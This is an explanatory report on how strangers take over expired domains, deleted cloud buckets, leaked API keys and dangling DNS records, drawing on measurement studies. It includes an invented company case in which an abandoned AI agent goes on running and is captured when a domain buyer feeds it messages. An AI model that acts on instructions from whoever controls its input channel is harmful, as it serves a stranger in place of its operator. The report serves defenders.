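# Third-party takeover of abandoned domains, storage buckets and credentials

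## What can a stranger take over when an owner disappears?

An organisation on the internet relies on identifiers and credentials that other parties issue to it. An identifier is a name that other systems use to find or recognise something, such as the domain for a website and email, the name of a storage bucket or software package, or a phone number that receives login codes. A credential is a secret, such as a password or key, that proves the right to use a service. When the organisation closes, or the person who ran a project dies or loses interest, other people's systems often go on trusting its identifiers and credentials, and a stranger may be able to claim or use them. Takeover means gaining control of an abandoned identifier, account, credential or running program without the former owner's consent.

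Advertisers, criminals and security researchers have long taken over abandoned domains. The same could happen to AI agents, which are programs that act for someone using that person's accounts and keys. If the operator disappears, the agent might keep running on its own, or someone else might use it for another purpose. Older, simpler takeovers are the best evidence of which is more likely.

### Domains, buckets, keys and agents

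A domain name, such as example.com, is a readable address. Computers find each other by number, and the Domain Name System (DNS) is the worldwide directory that turns names into numbers. ICANN is the non-profit body that coordinates the system. According to its guide *Domain Name Industry*, a registry keeps the records of all names under one ending, such as .com, and a registrar is a company through which the public registers them. Under ICANN's definition, registration gives the customer, or registrant, the right to use a name for a set time. The registrant does not own the name and may lose the right to use it by not renewing.

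The registrant, or a hosting company acting for them, publishes DNS records, which direct browsers and mail servers to the right machines. Records also create subdomains, such as shop.example.com, each of which can point to a different company's machines. A record keeps pointing to the same place until someone edits it, even if nothing is there any more.

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps most bucket names in one shared namespace, so only one customer can hold a given name at a time. Under AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules*, anyone can take a name once its holder deletes the bucket. Similarly, developers keep source code in an online repository and publish finished pieces of it as packages, which other programs fetch by name.

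An API key is a code that a program sends with each request so that a paid service can bill the right customer. An access token does a similar job, often for a shorter time. The service issues it after the user approves, and the program presents it in place of the user's password. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that anyone who has them can use in the same way as any other holder, so the token alone is not enough to distinguish its owner from someone who found it.

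An AI agent uses a language model to choose each step and software tools to carry it out. It reads a message, calls a service, checks the result and continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The model usually runs on a provider's machines, which the agent reaches with an API key. The agent also needs a server that someone pays for, a channel for receiving instructions, and accounts to act through.

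### The conditions for a takeover

In every case, the owner has stopped looking after an identifier or secret that other systems still rely on, and a stranger can claim or use it. If any of these conditions is missing, the stranger has little to take or no way to take it.

Even an active owner can neglect a domain. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) describes how the developers of Gimp, a free photo editor, once failed to renew gimp.org. Users noticed the outage, and the project recovered the name during the grace period. After a company closes, its users may still complain, but nobody is left to act on the complaints.

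Reliance on an abandoned resource is harder to see, because it sits in other people's systems. Benedictine University in the United States used backup name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries) under another organisation's domain, which expired in 2012. An expired domain goes offline for some weeks before release, partly so that the outage alerts its owner. The university's remaining name servers kept answering, so the outage alerted no one. A search-marketing company then bought the domain, and its servers answered every query with the address of an advertising site. While this lasted, some of the university's web visits and email intermittently went astray, although its own domain had never lapsed. Reliance can also last for years. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites the domain of an analytics service that shut down in 2014. Someone later re-registered it to serve code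 that steals card numbers, and the code still reached more than 40 online shops.

Some systems miss a change of owner because they check ownership only once. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) studied services that accept control of a domain as proof of identity. One of them, the Ethereum Name Service, links domains to cryptocurrency wallets in two ways. It checks the older kind of link only when the user creates it, and 24% of those links were still in place after the domain registration behind them had ended. It checks the newer kind at every use, so a stale link fails.

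Whether a stranger can take over an abandoned name depends on the issuer's rules and prices. Schulmann's *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* reports a study of abandoned cloud resources between 2020 and 2023, in which attackers targeted cheap resources that they could request by a name they chose. They mostly avoided IP addresses because cloud platforms assign them at random from a large pool.

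A name can also disappear and return without being available to a stranger in between. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) uses 89 days of data from a public list of tool servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to software tools. It recorded 764 names that disappeared and came back, most of them with identical content, which suggests brief technical faults. The list ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified domain, so a newcomer would need control of that account or domain to take over the name. The data could not show whether any name had changed hands. This protection can fail if a domain lapses and someone else registers it.

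### What the new holder inherits

Lever and colleagues coined the term residual trust for a domain's past reputation, which passes to the next owner without notice. The idea extends to any identifier that people and machines go on trusting after its owner has changed. One of their cases is debian-multimedia.org, an unofficial source of software for Debian, a version of Linux. Many users had set their machines to fetch updates from it. The owner moved to a new name, the old one expired, and a party unknown to the Debian community registered it. That party could then offer updates to every machine that still listed the address. Digital signatures gave some protection, but users can ignore a warning, and Debian's maintainers had to ask people to remove the entry by hand.

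A new owner can also inherit a domain's bad reputation. In 2013 the promoters of a Christian film, *Unstoppable*, bought a domain that a previous holder had used for spam. Facebook's filters blocked the domain, and the film's producer and fans protested against what they saw as censorship.

Lever and colleagues argue that many seemingly unrelated security problems share this cause. The argument is persuasive for names but fits secrets less well, because when a stranger finds a working key, no ownership has transferred and the key still gives the access that was granted to someone else.

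### Three routes

A stranger can usually claim a released name without breaking in, by paying the ordinary fee. The registry or cloud company then treats the stranger as the legitimate holder. The stranger doesn't get the old files or messages, but does receive new visits, emails and automatic requests sent to the name. The former owner may have no way to get it back.

The stranger must first find a secret that still works, perhaps in published code or on an old laptop. They can then do whatever the secret permits until the issuer stops accepting it, and the original holder, if there still is one, can keep using it at the same time. Time limits are often optional. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends giving each key an expiry date, but a key can stay valid indefinitely unless the customer's administrators impose a maximum lifetime. A stranger who uses such a key uses up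 the customer's quota.

A stranger who logs in to an account that still exists can also see its past records, such as stored documents, contacts and payroll data. The most common proofs of identity at login are an email address and a phone number. Both can lapse, and a stranger who takes one over may be able to enter the accounts that rely on it. Dylan Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security bought the domain of a failed startup and re-created its employees' email addresses. He then used Google's sign-in button to enter the old employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and HR services that held social security numbers. He could not read the old emails. SC Media's *Millions of online accounts tied to failed startups can be taken over* reported his conference talk in January 2025. The demonstration used a single domain, so the "millions" are an estimate of exposed accounts,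 not a count of break-ins. Google first told Ayrey that the behaviour was intended and later, according to SC Media UK, revised its guidance on sign-in.

### Lookalike names, theft and sale

Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a well-known name and waiting for people to make the mistake. The owner still holds the real name, so the stranger inherits nothing. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues similarly distinguish squatting, which is acquiring a new name in the hope that it will become valuable, from takeover, which is gaining control of an existing one.

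An attacker who steals a domain from an active organisation gains a trusted name, but the organisation will probably notice quickly, since its website and email depend on the domain, and it can demand the name back. *Domijn* (2026) examines the risk that an attacker takes over an organisation's domain and stresses the role of the registrar's web portal, where the customer manages the registration. Strong logins at the registrar help prevent such theft, but they do not protect an expired domain, which another customer can buy openly.

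A sale is a borderline case because users' trust passes to a stranger, but it is not a takeover under the definition used here, since the owner agreed to it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention an attacker who bought a company whose WordPress plugin had over 20,000 active installations, and then published versions with a back door.

### A company closes

Tidewell, an invented company of six people, provides booking software for dental practices. It closes on 31 January. The founder pays the last wages, cancels the company card and starts another job.

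Before closing the cloud account, she deletes the bucket holding the script that the practices' websites load to show their booking forms. The bucket's name returns to the shared pool, and AWS warns that whoever takes it next may receive requests meant for the old bucket. AWS advises customers to empty an unwanted bucket and keep it, but a company that is winding up has no account to keep it in. AWS would let her reopen the account until 1 May, 90 days after closure, but this does not reserve the name. Since March 2026 AWS has offered names that belong permanently to one account, but customers must opt in, and Tidewell's bucket is older. In March a stranger creates a bucket with the old name. Several practices never removed the script from their pages, so their patients' browsers now run whatever file the stranger puts in the bucket. One practice had also pointed a subdomain at the bucket,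 so the stranger's files now appear under that practice's address.

The registration of tidewell.example runs out on 1 April. The registrar sends three reminders, about a month before expiry, a week before and within five days after, as ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) describes. They go to the founder's Tidewell mailbox, which she no longer opens. On 16 May, at the end of the usual 45-day limit, the registrar deletes the domain, and the website and email stop. She could still pay to restore it for the next 30 days. Five days after that, on 20 June, the name becomes available to whoever registers it first. A drop-catcher, a firm that re-registers expired domains the moment they become available, takes it within seconds and sells it on. Infoblox, a DNS security company, classed nearly a fifth of the new registrations it saw under generic top-level domains in the first half of 2026 as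 drop-caught.

The buyer can now receive mail for any Tidewell address. The founder never closed the company's HR account, so the buyer can reset its password and read the payroll records of six people. The buyer can't get into the code repository, because its login requires both an emailed link and a code sent by text message. The phone company has given Tidewell's cancelled number to a new customer, and neither that customer nor the buyer knows of the other. The buyer can, however, take over Tidewell's Java package. The company published it through Maven Central, a public library of Java software where, as Thottungal Valapu and colleagues explain, whoever controls a company's domain can publish under its name. After proving control of the domain, the buyer can issue a new version to every program that updates the package automatically.

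Two API keys still work after the closure. The key for a text-message service expires automatically on 30 June. The key for the language model has no expiry date and draws on a prepaid balance. A developer had once copied it into a public repository by mistake.

Tidewell's AI agent used that second key. It answered the practices' emails and moved appointments, running on a server that the founder had rented from a separate hosting company, paid for a year in advance and forgotten. From February it is an abandoned agent, one that still runs although no operator directs or watches it, and it keeps answering a dwindling number of emails. On 16 May its mail server disappears along with the domain, and the agent keeps checking a mailbox it cannot reach. In July the domain's buyer sets up a mail server at the old address. The agent connects to it, and from then on it reads and acts on only messages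 that the buyer has written or let through. It has become a captured agent, an abandoned agent that a third party directs, although the buyer never touched the server it runs on.

In August someone else finds the exposed key and spends the rest of the balance. The model provider rejects the agent's next request, and the agent stops. To keep running without an operator, it would have needed its own money, computing and credentials by then. Its program stays on the server until 31 January, when the prepaid year ends and the hosting company wipes the disk.

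## Who re-registers expired domains, and what still arrives at them?

Tidewell's domain became available for anyone to register 80 days after its registration expired. That is the usual interval for a .com name, although only the last 35 days are the same for every name. In *WHOIS Lost in Translation*, Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016) followed 7.4 million names under .com and four other endings for up to ten months and found that registrars have considerable freedom over how long they hold an expired name before releasing it.

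### From missed renewal to deletion

When a .com registration expires, the registry renews the name for a year and gives the registrar 45 days to cancel the renewal without paying for it. If the customer has not paid, the registrar normally cancels shortly before the deadline by asking the registry to delete the name. However, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* lets registrars delete a registration at any time after expiry, so this first stage can last anywhere from almost no time to 45 days.

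The website and email may keep working for much of that time. ICANN requires the registrar to disable the domain for at least the last eight days in which the owner can still renew it before deletion. If the registrar sends visitors to a page of its own, the page must announce the expiry and explain how to renew. The outage matters because emailed reminders often fail to reach the owner. Lever and colleagues call a domain "tucked" if all its contact addresses are at that domain, as the Tidewell founder's were. ICANN recommends, but does not require, that registrars try another address if they have one.

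The registrar's request for deletion starts a 30-day redemption period, during which the registry keeps the name disabled but Tidewell's founder could still have paid to get it back. For the five days after that, nobody can restore or buy the name.

| Stage | Length | Does the name work? | Who can get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After expiry | Up to 45 days, at the registrar's choice | Often at first, but not in the last eight days | The former owner, by renewing, or a buyer at the registrar's auction |
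| Redemption period | 30 days | No | The former owner, usually for a higher fee |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | No | Nobody |
| Released | From day 80 if the registrar used all 45 days | Depends on the new owner | Anyone, first come, first served |

According to ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP) and Expired Domain Deletion Policy (EDDP)*, a registrar must normally delete a name that the customer does not renew, but it may keep the name if, for example, the customer is in bankruptcy proceedings, the name is the subject of a lawsuit, or the name's servers answer DNS queries for other people's domains. The last exception seems to fit the expired domain behind Benedictine University's backup name servers, but it does not require the registrar to keep such a name. Country-code domains follow their own rules, and Infoblox notes that some have a shorter recovery window or no redemption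 period.

### Sales before deletion

A registrar has a reason to use the full 45 days, since it can try to sell the name in the meantime. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reports that GoDaddy, a large registrar, charged customers a higher fee from the 19th day after expiry and put the name up for auction from the 26th. Other registrars sold names through outside auction houses, while Gandi gave its customers all 45 days to renew at no extra charge.

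The registrar and the auction house keep the auction proceeds, and the former owner gets nothing. The registrar risks very little, because it can delete an unsold name before the registry's renewal fee falls due. Any consent the former owner gave is in the small print of the registration agreement. Under ICANN's policy, though, whoever held the name at expiry keeps the right to renew it until the recovery stages end, even if the registrar has already changed the registrant's name on the record, so an auction sale is provisional until then.

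These sales are hard for outsiders to see. The domain keeps its original creation date, so a ten-year-old domain still looks ten years old under its new holder. Some spam filters and blacklists check domains when they are registered, and these sales involve no new registration.

### The race to re-register

Names that find no buyer at this stage go back to the registry, which releases a batch every day. For *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018) collected the registry's lists of .com names due for deletion over eight weeks in early 2018, about 4.6 million names. The registry, Verisign, began deleting at 2 pm Eastern Time each day and took about an hour to delete between 66,000 and 112,000 names. Buyers re-registered 9.5% of the names with a delay of zero seconds, and 11.2% by the end of the day.

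People can't type fast enough to register a name the moment it is deleted, so someone who wants an expiring name orders it from a drop-catching service. The service floods the registry with requests around the time it expects the deletion. Verisign deletes names in a predictable but unpublished order. Lauinger and colleagues worked out the order from the data and think the services have too. If a service wins a name that several customers ordered, they bid against each other in a private auction. The service's fee alone is two to ten times the price of an ordinary registration, and an auction can push the total well beyond that.

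The registry limits how many requests each registrar may send, so drop-catching services own registrars in bulk. Lauinger and colleagues grouped registrars that shared contact details and found that the three largest services controlled 75% of all accredited registrars in 2016. Drop-catching accounted for at least 80% of all attempts to create a domain but at most 9.5% of the successful ones. Some drop-catching registrars succeeded in only one attempt in 2,000, while an ordinary registrar may succeed in more than 99 of 100.

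In the 2017 study, most re-registered names showed only advertisements, and the buyers seemed to be making money from stray visitors or waiting to resell. Lauinger and colleagues also cite work by Miramirkhani's group, in which fewer than 11% of re-registered domains hosted any real content. That group found that a name was more likely to attract a buyer if it was short, old or heavily visited, or if someone had used it maliciously before.

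Across the ten months of the 2016 study, Lauinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of expired .com names found a new holder within 300 days of expiry, with higher rates for older names. The figure leaves out sales before deletion, so the true share of names that changed hands is higher, but still a minority. The chance that a stranger takes over an abandoned domain varies with the name's resale value. The abilities of a program that depends on the domain, such as Tidewell's agent, don't affect that chance unless the buyer knows about the program.

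### The market in 2026

Infoblox found that nearly a fifth of new registrations under generic top-level domains in the first half of 2026 were names that had been registered before. The company uses "dropcatch" for any name that disappears and comes back with a new creation date, whether a service caught it within a second or a hobbyist registered it three years later. The figure therefore covers re-registration in general, and drop-catching in the strict sense is some part of it.

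On that definition, Infoblox saw about 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic endings, and about 65,000 including country endings. Re-registrations made up 24.5% of new .com registrations and close to 30% of new .net and .xyz registrations. These figures are probably too low. Many country registries do not publish creation dates, so returning names are hard to tell from new ones, and names sold before deletion keep their old dates and drop out of the count. The percentages are not comparable with Lauinger and colleagues' 20%, which is a share of all expired names.

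GoDaddy handled the most re-registrations, with a median of 5,246 a day, followed by Namecheap with 4,385 and the specialist service DropCatch.com with 3,568. Infoblox tried to find out how many buyers were using the names and how many were holding them as investments, but gave up because privacy services hide buyers' identities and a name that shows advertisements one month may become a working site the next.

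Some buyers re-register expired domains to sell them back to their former owners. Infoblox once forgot to renew a domain that it used only internally, and the new holder asked for $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the domain is still for sale, now for more than $52,000. Infoblox knows of other organisations that were asked for more than $100,000 for their lost internal domains.

### What still arrives

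A domain that interests no investor may still be valuable to someone who wants to misuse it. For example, a name server or a service that phone apps contact in the background can have a long, ugly domain that never hosted a website worth visiting. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by Miramirkhani and colleagues, examines how many such domains a stranger could register at the ordinary price and what the stranger would receive.

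The researchers chose names by how many DNS lookups they had received under the old registration, using a commercial database of past queries. They set a threshold from a trial on names dropped in June 2019. Lookups after re-registration were generally about a tenth of the earlier total, and every sampled name with more than a million lookups before expiry received at least 10,000 within two weeks of its new registration. The researchers then monitored the daily lists of dropped names under five common top-level domains for a month from August 2019.

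The researchers found 550 names above the threshold. Many were spelling variants of one another, so they set aside 321 near-duplicates, usually keeping the busiest of each set. Other buyers had already registered 57 of the remaining 229. The other 172, three-quarters of the names the researchers wanted, were still available even though each had received more than a million lookups. The researchers registered all 172, in addition to 29 from a pilot phase. The 201 names cost $1,464.64 in total, a little over $7 each.

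They put a server behind each name that answered a few common kinds of request and recorded everything. Between August and December 2019, the 201 names received 650,737,621 requests from 5,540,379 internet addresses. Much of this traffic had nothing to do with the names, because bots eventually try every machine on the internet. About 229 million of the requests went to two remote-login services that bots often target. Public blocklists alone marked about 1.87 million of the addresses as suspicious.

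To see how much traffic the names themselves attracted, the researchers ran 52 identical servers without domain names. The quieter domains received traffic from about as many addresses as these servers, so they had almost no residual traffic. The busiest domains received traffic from more than ten times as many addresses as the busiest nameless servers. Nearly all the danger came from a small group of domains, and the number of lookups before expiry only roughly predicted which ones.

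One name in that group had belonged to a tracker, a server that helps people who share files find each other. Another had collected usage statistics from university computer labs, and a third was a contact point for widely used Android software that controls a phone's vibration. The group also included the names of old command-and-control servers, which send instructions to infected machines, and two names from a security company's sinkhole, a server that defenders use to receive traffic infected machines meant for their controllers. Traffic to some of the names did not fade over the months. By combining the requests with web archives and mentions elsewhere on the internet, So and colleagues confidently identified what 128 of the names had been used for, and a malicious buyer could do the same.

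Encryption does not help the senders, because a browser's secure connection protects a message only on its way to whoever now runs the domain. The new owner can get a valid certificate for the name within minutes, so the sender's software detects nothing wrong.

The .mobi registry moved its WHOIS server, which answers queries about who holds a domain, to a new address and let the old address's domain expire. In 2024, the security company watchTowr registered that domain for $20 and set up its own WHOIS server there. Within days, the server received about 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 machines, including mail servers belonging to governments and armed forces.

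Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's identity, were also still querying the old server. Some of them used the contact address in its reply to decide who could approve a certificate for a .mobi name. watchTowr showed that one authority, GlobalSign, would offer an address watchTowr had chosen as the approver for microsoft.mobi, and stopped before obtaining a certificate. The registry still formally controlled .mobi, but other people's software had kept the old server's address in its settings.

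Such settings are common in software that nobody maintains any more. Lever and colleagues inspected about 40,000 Firefox add-ons and found 159 expired domains that anyone could register, in addresses that the add-ons contacted or that their developers had given. Some of the add-ons had tens of thousands of installations. Email also still arrives at expired domains, including password-reset messages, which can give access to accounts elsewhere.

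### Malicious buyers

Lever and colleagues made the first large count of harm from expired domains. Over six years, they compared expired domains with public blacklists and with the names that malware samples looked up. They found 27,758 domains that were blacklisted only after they had expired and changed owner, or 8.7% of all the names on those lists. They also found 238,279 domains that malware contacted after they had expired and changed owner. They treat this contact as a sign of malicious re-registration, but it is weaker evidence than a blacklist entry because malware also contacts harmless sites.

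The blacklist cases rose from 784 in the years 2009 to 2012 to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone. In early 2018, Lauinger and colleagues found that buyers re-registered some 9,000 .com names a day on the day they were deleted. At that rate, the 27,758 blacklisted names equal about three days of same-day re-registrations. Blacklists miss many malicious domains, and the figures come from different years, but these errors would have to be very large for the typical buyer of an expired domain to be a criminal.

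The criminals who do buy expired domains can spend heavily on them. Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes one that the company calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. Most carry pirated football streams, aimed largely at Vietnamese viewers, that direct people to betting sites. Many of the domains are cheap new names that resemble the streaming brands. The others are expired names that had reputable owners, including a General Electric health initiative and a French football club. One had belonged to Ve Interactive, a British advertising company that collapsed in 2017, and thousands of unrelated websites still contact that domain every day.

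Infoblox found prices for about 160 of the expired names, totaling more than $430,000. It extrapolated from those to estimate that the whole collection cost over $7 million, which would correspond to about 2,600 purchases at the same average of roughly $2,700. That estimate is too high if the 160 cost more than the rest, which is possible because prices are easiest to find for names sold at public auction. Most of the purchases went through GoDaddy, whose auctions include names that have not yet been deleted, so some of Sable Squirrel's may never have gone through the daily race for deleted names.

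The median time from a domain's purchase to its first use was about five days. Of the domains that Infoblox could trace, 24% were live on the day of purchase, three-quarters within a week and 94% within two weeks. Buying rose before the 2026 football World Cup, with about 12% of purchases made in May of that year. If a buyer like this one takes a lost domain, an owner who notices a month later will probably find it already in use.

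In late 2025 the operators also turned some of the streaming sites into command-and-control servers, including about 350 in a single wave in December. Infoblox has linked more than 31,000 malware samples to Sable Squirrel's domains. Around 12% of the networks it protects had looked up one of the dual-purpose domains since the wave began, although a lookup could come from an infected computer or from an employee watching football. Vietnamese authorities froze the best-known sites in February 2026 and charged 30 people in March. Infoblox thinks the case very likely concerns the same group. New registrations almost stopped for a month and then passed their earlier level.

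A second buyer in Infoblox's reports took over a domain that a marketing start-up had used to serve scripts to its customers' websites. A larger company had bought the start-up and let the domain lapse. Major news sites kept requesting files from it for years and got no reply, which nobody seems to have noticed. In February 2026 the buyer, which Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel, registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. Other buyers specialise in expired domains that criminals once used, because they want the traffic that Infoblox still sees coming from hacked websites.

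### Former owners who keep their hold

A domain's former owner may also keep powers that came with it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call a link to a domain a "zombie" if it stays valid after the registration under which it was created ends. They looked for zombies among website certificates, in Maven Central and in the Ethereum Name Service, and inferred the end of a registration from official creation dates or from a gap of at least 80 days in the DNS record. Their method misses domains bought from their owners or at a registrar's auction, because these keep their registration.

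A certificate authority issues a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and the applicant keeps the matching private key. If the domain expires, the certificate remains valid until its own end date. A former holder who can divert visitors to another server, for instance by tampering with DNS answers, can use the old certificate and key to pass that server off as the real site.

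One study collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. At any one time, about 2.7% of them were "zombies", certificates still valid after the domain had gone. The study could follow 675,000 zombies until they stopped being valid. Half lasted 75 days or more after the domain had gone, and the issuers revoked only 4.3%. For 33,000 of them, someone else registered the domain while the old certificate was still valid. In 7,300 of those cases, a server was still presenting the old certificate after the new registration, at a median of 49 days.

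These numbers are weak evidence about owners who disappear. The sample contains only new domains, and of those that produced a zombie, nearly four in five were gone within 18 days and two in five within the five-day period in which a registrar can cancel a new name. People do not usually abandon a business in its first week, so the pattern fits bulk registration by spammers and registries' removal of abusive names much better.

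Maven Central is closer to the Tidewell case. Of its 31,853 namespaces that derive from a domain, 4,842 (15.2%) were based on a domain whose registration had ended, and for half of these it had ended at least three and a half years earlier. Maven Central checks control of the domain only once, when the developer claims the namespace, so a developer who later loses the domain can still publish. Someone who then registers the domain can also request the namespace, but Maven Central staff review such requests by hand, and Tidewell's buyer would have had to pass that review.

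The researchers knew roughly when the domain registration had ended for 4,053 of the zombie namespaces. In 547 of them, a new package version appeared after that date, and in 214, one appeared after another registration of the same domain had begun. Any program that updates the package automatically would have fetched the new version. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues did not compare the packages' contents or signing keys, so whether any of the 214 carried malicious code is unknown. A developer who forgot to renew a domain but kept fixing bugs would leave the same trace. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, announced in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but new versions were still appearing in some zombie namespaces in 2026.

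The Ethereum Name Service has the fewest cases, but they are the most persistent. It checks 1,882 of its links only at creation, and Thottungal Valapu and colleagues give counts of zombies among them that range from 423 to 456 in different parts of the paper. Half are at least 1.9 years old. A new owner of the domain could overwrite the link by repeating the process, but none has. Someone who sends money to the name may therefore be paying whoever held the domain years ago. Nobody can tell how often this has happened, because Ethereum's public records show which wallet received a payment but not whether the sender typed its address or the name.

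## How does a forgotten DNS record let someone take over a subdomain?

Many of an organisation's DNS records point to servers or storage that it rents from a cloud company. If the organisation gives up one of these resources but leaves the DNS record in place, the record is called a dangling record. A stranger who then claims the resource controls what visitors see at that subdomain, even though the organisation still owns the domain. This is called a subdomain takeover.

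### A record that outlives an exhibition

A fictional museum owns citymuseum.example and holds an exhibition about lanterns. Its designer rents a small web app from a cloud company and names it "lantern-show", and the company automatically gives the app the address lantern-show.cloudhost.example. That address would look poor on a poster, so the museum's IT department creates the subdomain lanterns.citymuseum.example with an alias (CNAME) record. The record directs browsers requesting the subdomain to the cloud company's address.

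When the exhibition ends, the designer deletes the app to stop the monthly charge but doesn't tell the IT department, so the alias stays. DNS records are public, and a stranger notices that this one points to a name that no longer exists. The stranger opens an account with the same cloud company, creates an app called "lantern-show" and asks the company to serve it at the museum's subdomain. If the company checks only that the subdomain points to the stranger's app, the request succeeds, because the museum's alias still points there.

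The stranger now controls what appears at lanterns.citymuseum.example without having accessed the museum's DNS account. The museum's main website works as before, so nobody there has a reason to investigate. If someone does notice, the museum can end the takeover by deleting the alias.

### Alias, address, name-server and mail records

Other kinds of record can dangle too. An address record gives a machine's numeric IP address. A name-server record lists the name servers for a domain or part of one, and a mail record identifies the machine that receives the domain's email.

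| Record | What the stranger must claim | How hard it is | What the stranger controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | The resource name or domain it points to | Easy if customers choose the names, or if the domain has lapsed | One subdomain |
| Address | One particular IP address | Hard, because cloud companies assign addresses at random | Every subdomain that points to the address |
| Name server | The name server's lapsed domain, or the abandoned entry at a DNS company | Easy if the domain has lapsed; otherwise it depends on the DNS company | Every name in that part of the domain, including new ones |
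| Mail | The mail server's lapsed domain or released name | Easy if the domain has lapsed | Incoming email |

An alias can also point to an ordinary domain that has lapsed. Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, describe a subdomain of msn.com, made for a Martha Stewart promotion, that still pointed to a sweepstakes domain nobody owned. A spammer registered that domain for a few dollars and could then send email as MSN.

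Dangling name-server records give an attacker the most control. Benedictine University was left with this kind of record when its backup name servers lost their domain in 2012. Silent Push's *DANGLEGEDDON* (2026) ranks dangling name-server records as the most urgent to fix and finds that they are also the rarest. One US federal agency in its sample had 221 dangling aliases, 10 dangling mail records and one dangling name-server record.

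Vulnerable domains look less rare across the internet as a whole. Portal and Burton of Infoblox say random sampling turns up thousands of domains a day that might be open to a related attack called Sitting Ducks. In that attack, a domain points to name servers that hold no data about it, and a stranger may be able to claim it there. Infoblox counts tens of thousands of domains taken this way since 2020.

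When a mail record is dangling, genuine messages fail to arrive until someone claims the mail server's name. That person then receives them, as the buyer of an expired domain does.

### Why attackers want an old subdomain

A new domain costs a few dollars, so attackers want a taken-over subdomain only if it offers something more. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) examines how controlling one part of a domain helps an attacker target another. Browsers and websites often treat all parts of a domain as having one owner, as the web's original designers assumed.

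A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, often to remember that the visitor has logged in. If the museum's online shop sets its login cookie for the whole of citymuseum.example, the browser also sends the cookie to lanterns.citymuseum.example, where the stranger may be able to copy it and enter the visitor's account without a password. A stranger who controls only a bucket can read only the cookies that scripts on the page can see, but one who controls a web app can also read cookies that the browser hides from scripts.

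Squarcina and colleagues collected about 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites and found 1,520 that a stranger could take over, spread across 887 sites. They collected cookies that looked like login cookies from 846 of those sites. On 687 of the 846 (81%), a stranger who took over the subdomain could have read at least one such cookie. Nearly all the sites had cookies the stranger could have replaced with their own. The researchers did not log in, so they couldn't say how many of the cookies would have given access to an account.

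Websites also keep allowlists of other sites that may supply files to their pages or read their data, and some of these lists include every subdomain of the site's own domain. Squarcina and colleagues found 63 hosts that would have let a claimable subdomain read data using the visitor's login, in addition to 116 that any website could already exploit. Claimable subdomains gave attackers no additional way around the rules about which scripts a page may load, because most of those rules were so loose that any website could get round them.

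Like the buyer of an expired domain, the stranger can get a valid certificate, often just by placing a file at the address. Visitors then see a name they recognise and the normal sign of a secure connection. Some phone browsers show only the end of a long address, which makes lanterns.citymuseum.example look even more like the museum's main site.

Search ranking is probably the most valuable thing the attacker inherits. Google doesn't publish its ranking formula, but a domain's age and reputation appear to count. Among the takeovers that Schulmann and her co-authors studied, 98.5% were on domains more than a year old, and most of those domains were more than ten years old.

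### Takeovers between 2020 and 2023

The 887 sites were open to takeover, but Squarcina and colleagues did not check whether attackers had taken over any of them. Earlier counts also measured exposure rather than attacks. In 2018 Kevin Borgolte's group found more than 700,000 domains pointing to cloud IP addresses that could be assigned to someone else, and estimated that an attacker could afford to keep requesting addresses until the right one came up.

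Schulmann, Jens Frieß and three colleagues looked for takeovers that had actually happened. In January 2020 they began monitoring about 1.5 million cloud-hosted addresses belonging to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. The list grew to 3.1 million by the end of the three-year study. Each week the team downloaded the home pages and, if a page left them unsure, the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines.

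After a few months, the researchers noticed that inactive addresses at several large organisations had become active again. All of them showed a similar maintenance message, in different languages, with thousands of other pages behind it. Organisations often change their own websites, so a change of content was not enough to prove a takeover. The researchers therefore looked for groups of sites that had changed in the same way within a short period, and read the new pages themselves.

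They extracted signatures from those pages. Each signature was a combination of keywords, scripts and sitemap features that the suspicious sites shared. They tested the signatures on a large set of clean websites and discarded any signature that matched a clean site. Registrars sometimes change the advertising on many unused domains at once, which could look like a coordinated attack, so the team also checked who managed the domains. In 89% of the groups with identical changes, the domains had at least two different registrars and owners. The team warned more than 300 organisations, which confirmed the takeovers.

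Across 12 cloud platforms, the method found 20,904 takeovers of 17,698 different addresses. They affected 31% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies, and one organisation lost more than 100 subdomains. Web apps on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, accounted for 8,347 takeovers, about 1.2% of the Azure web apps the team monitored. Amazon's storage buckets accounted for 5,876, or 0.5% of those monitored.

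In all 20,904 takeovers, the attacker claimed a resource whose name the customer chooses, as the museum's designer did, rather than an IP address. That includes the takeovers involving rented servers on Azure, which customers can reach through a name of their choice as well as an IP address. Borgolte's group had identified a real weakness, but attackers apparently preferred a method that needed only one attempt.

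The study shows convincingly that IP-address takeovers were not part of the mass campaigns, because its signatures detect material reused on many sites. It can't rule out a few targeted takeovers, since an attacker who claimed one valuable IP address and put up a careful copy of the old site would probably have escaped notice.

### Gambling pages and search spam

About three-quarters of the pages that Schulmann's team collected contained search spam, which exploits a domain's reputation to raise unrelated pages in search results. The attackers uploaded an average of 31,810 files per site. Two-thirds of the sites carried gambling content, much of it in Indonesian. Gambling is illegal in Indonesia, and the researchers suggest that betting sites use hidden advertising because they can't advertise openly.

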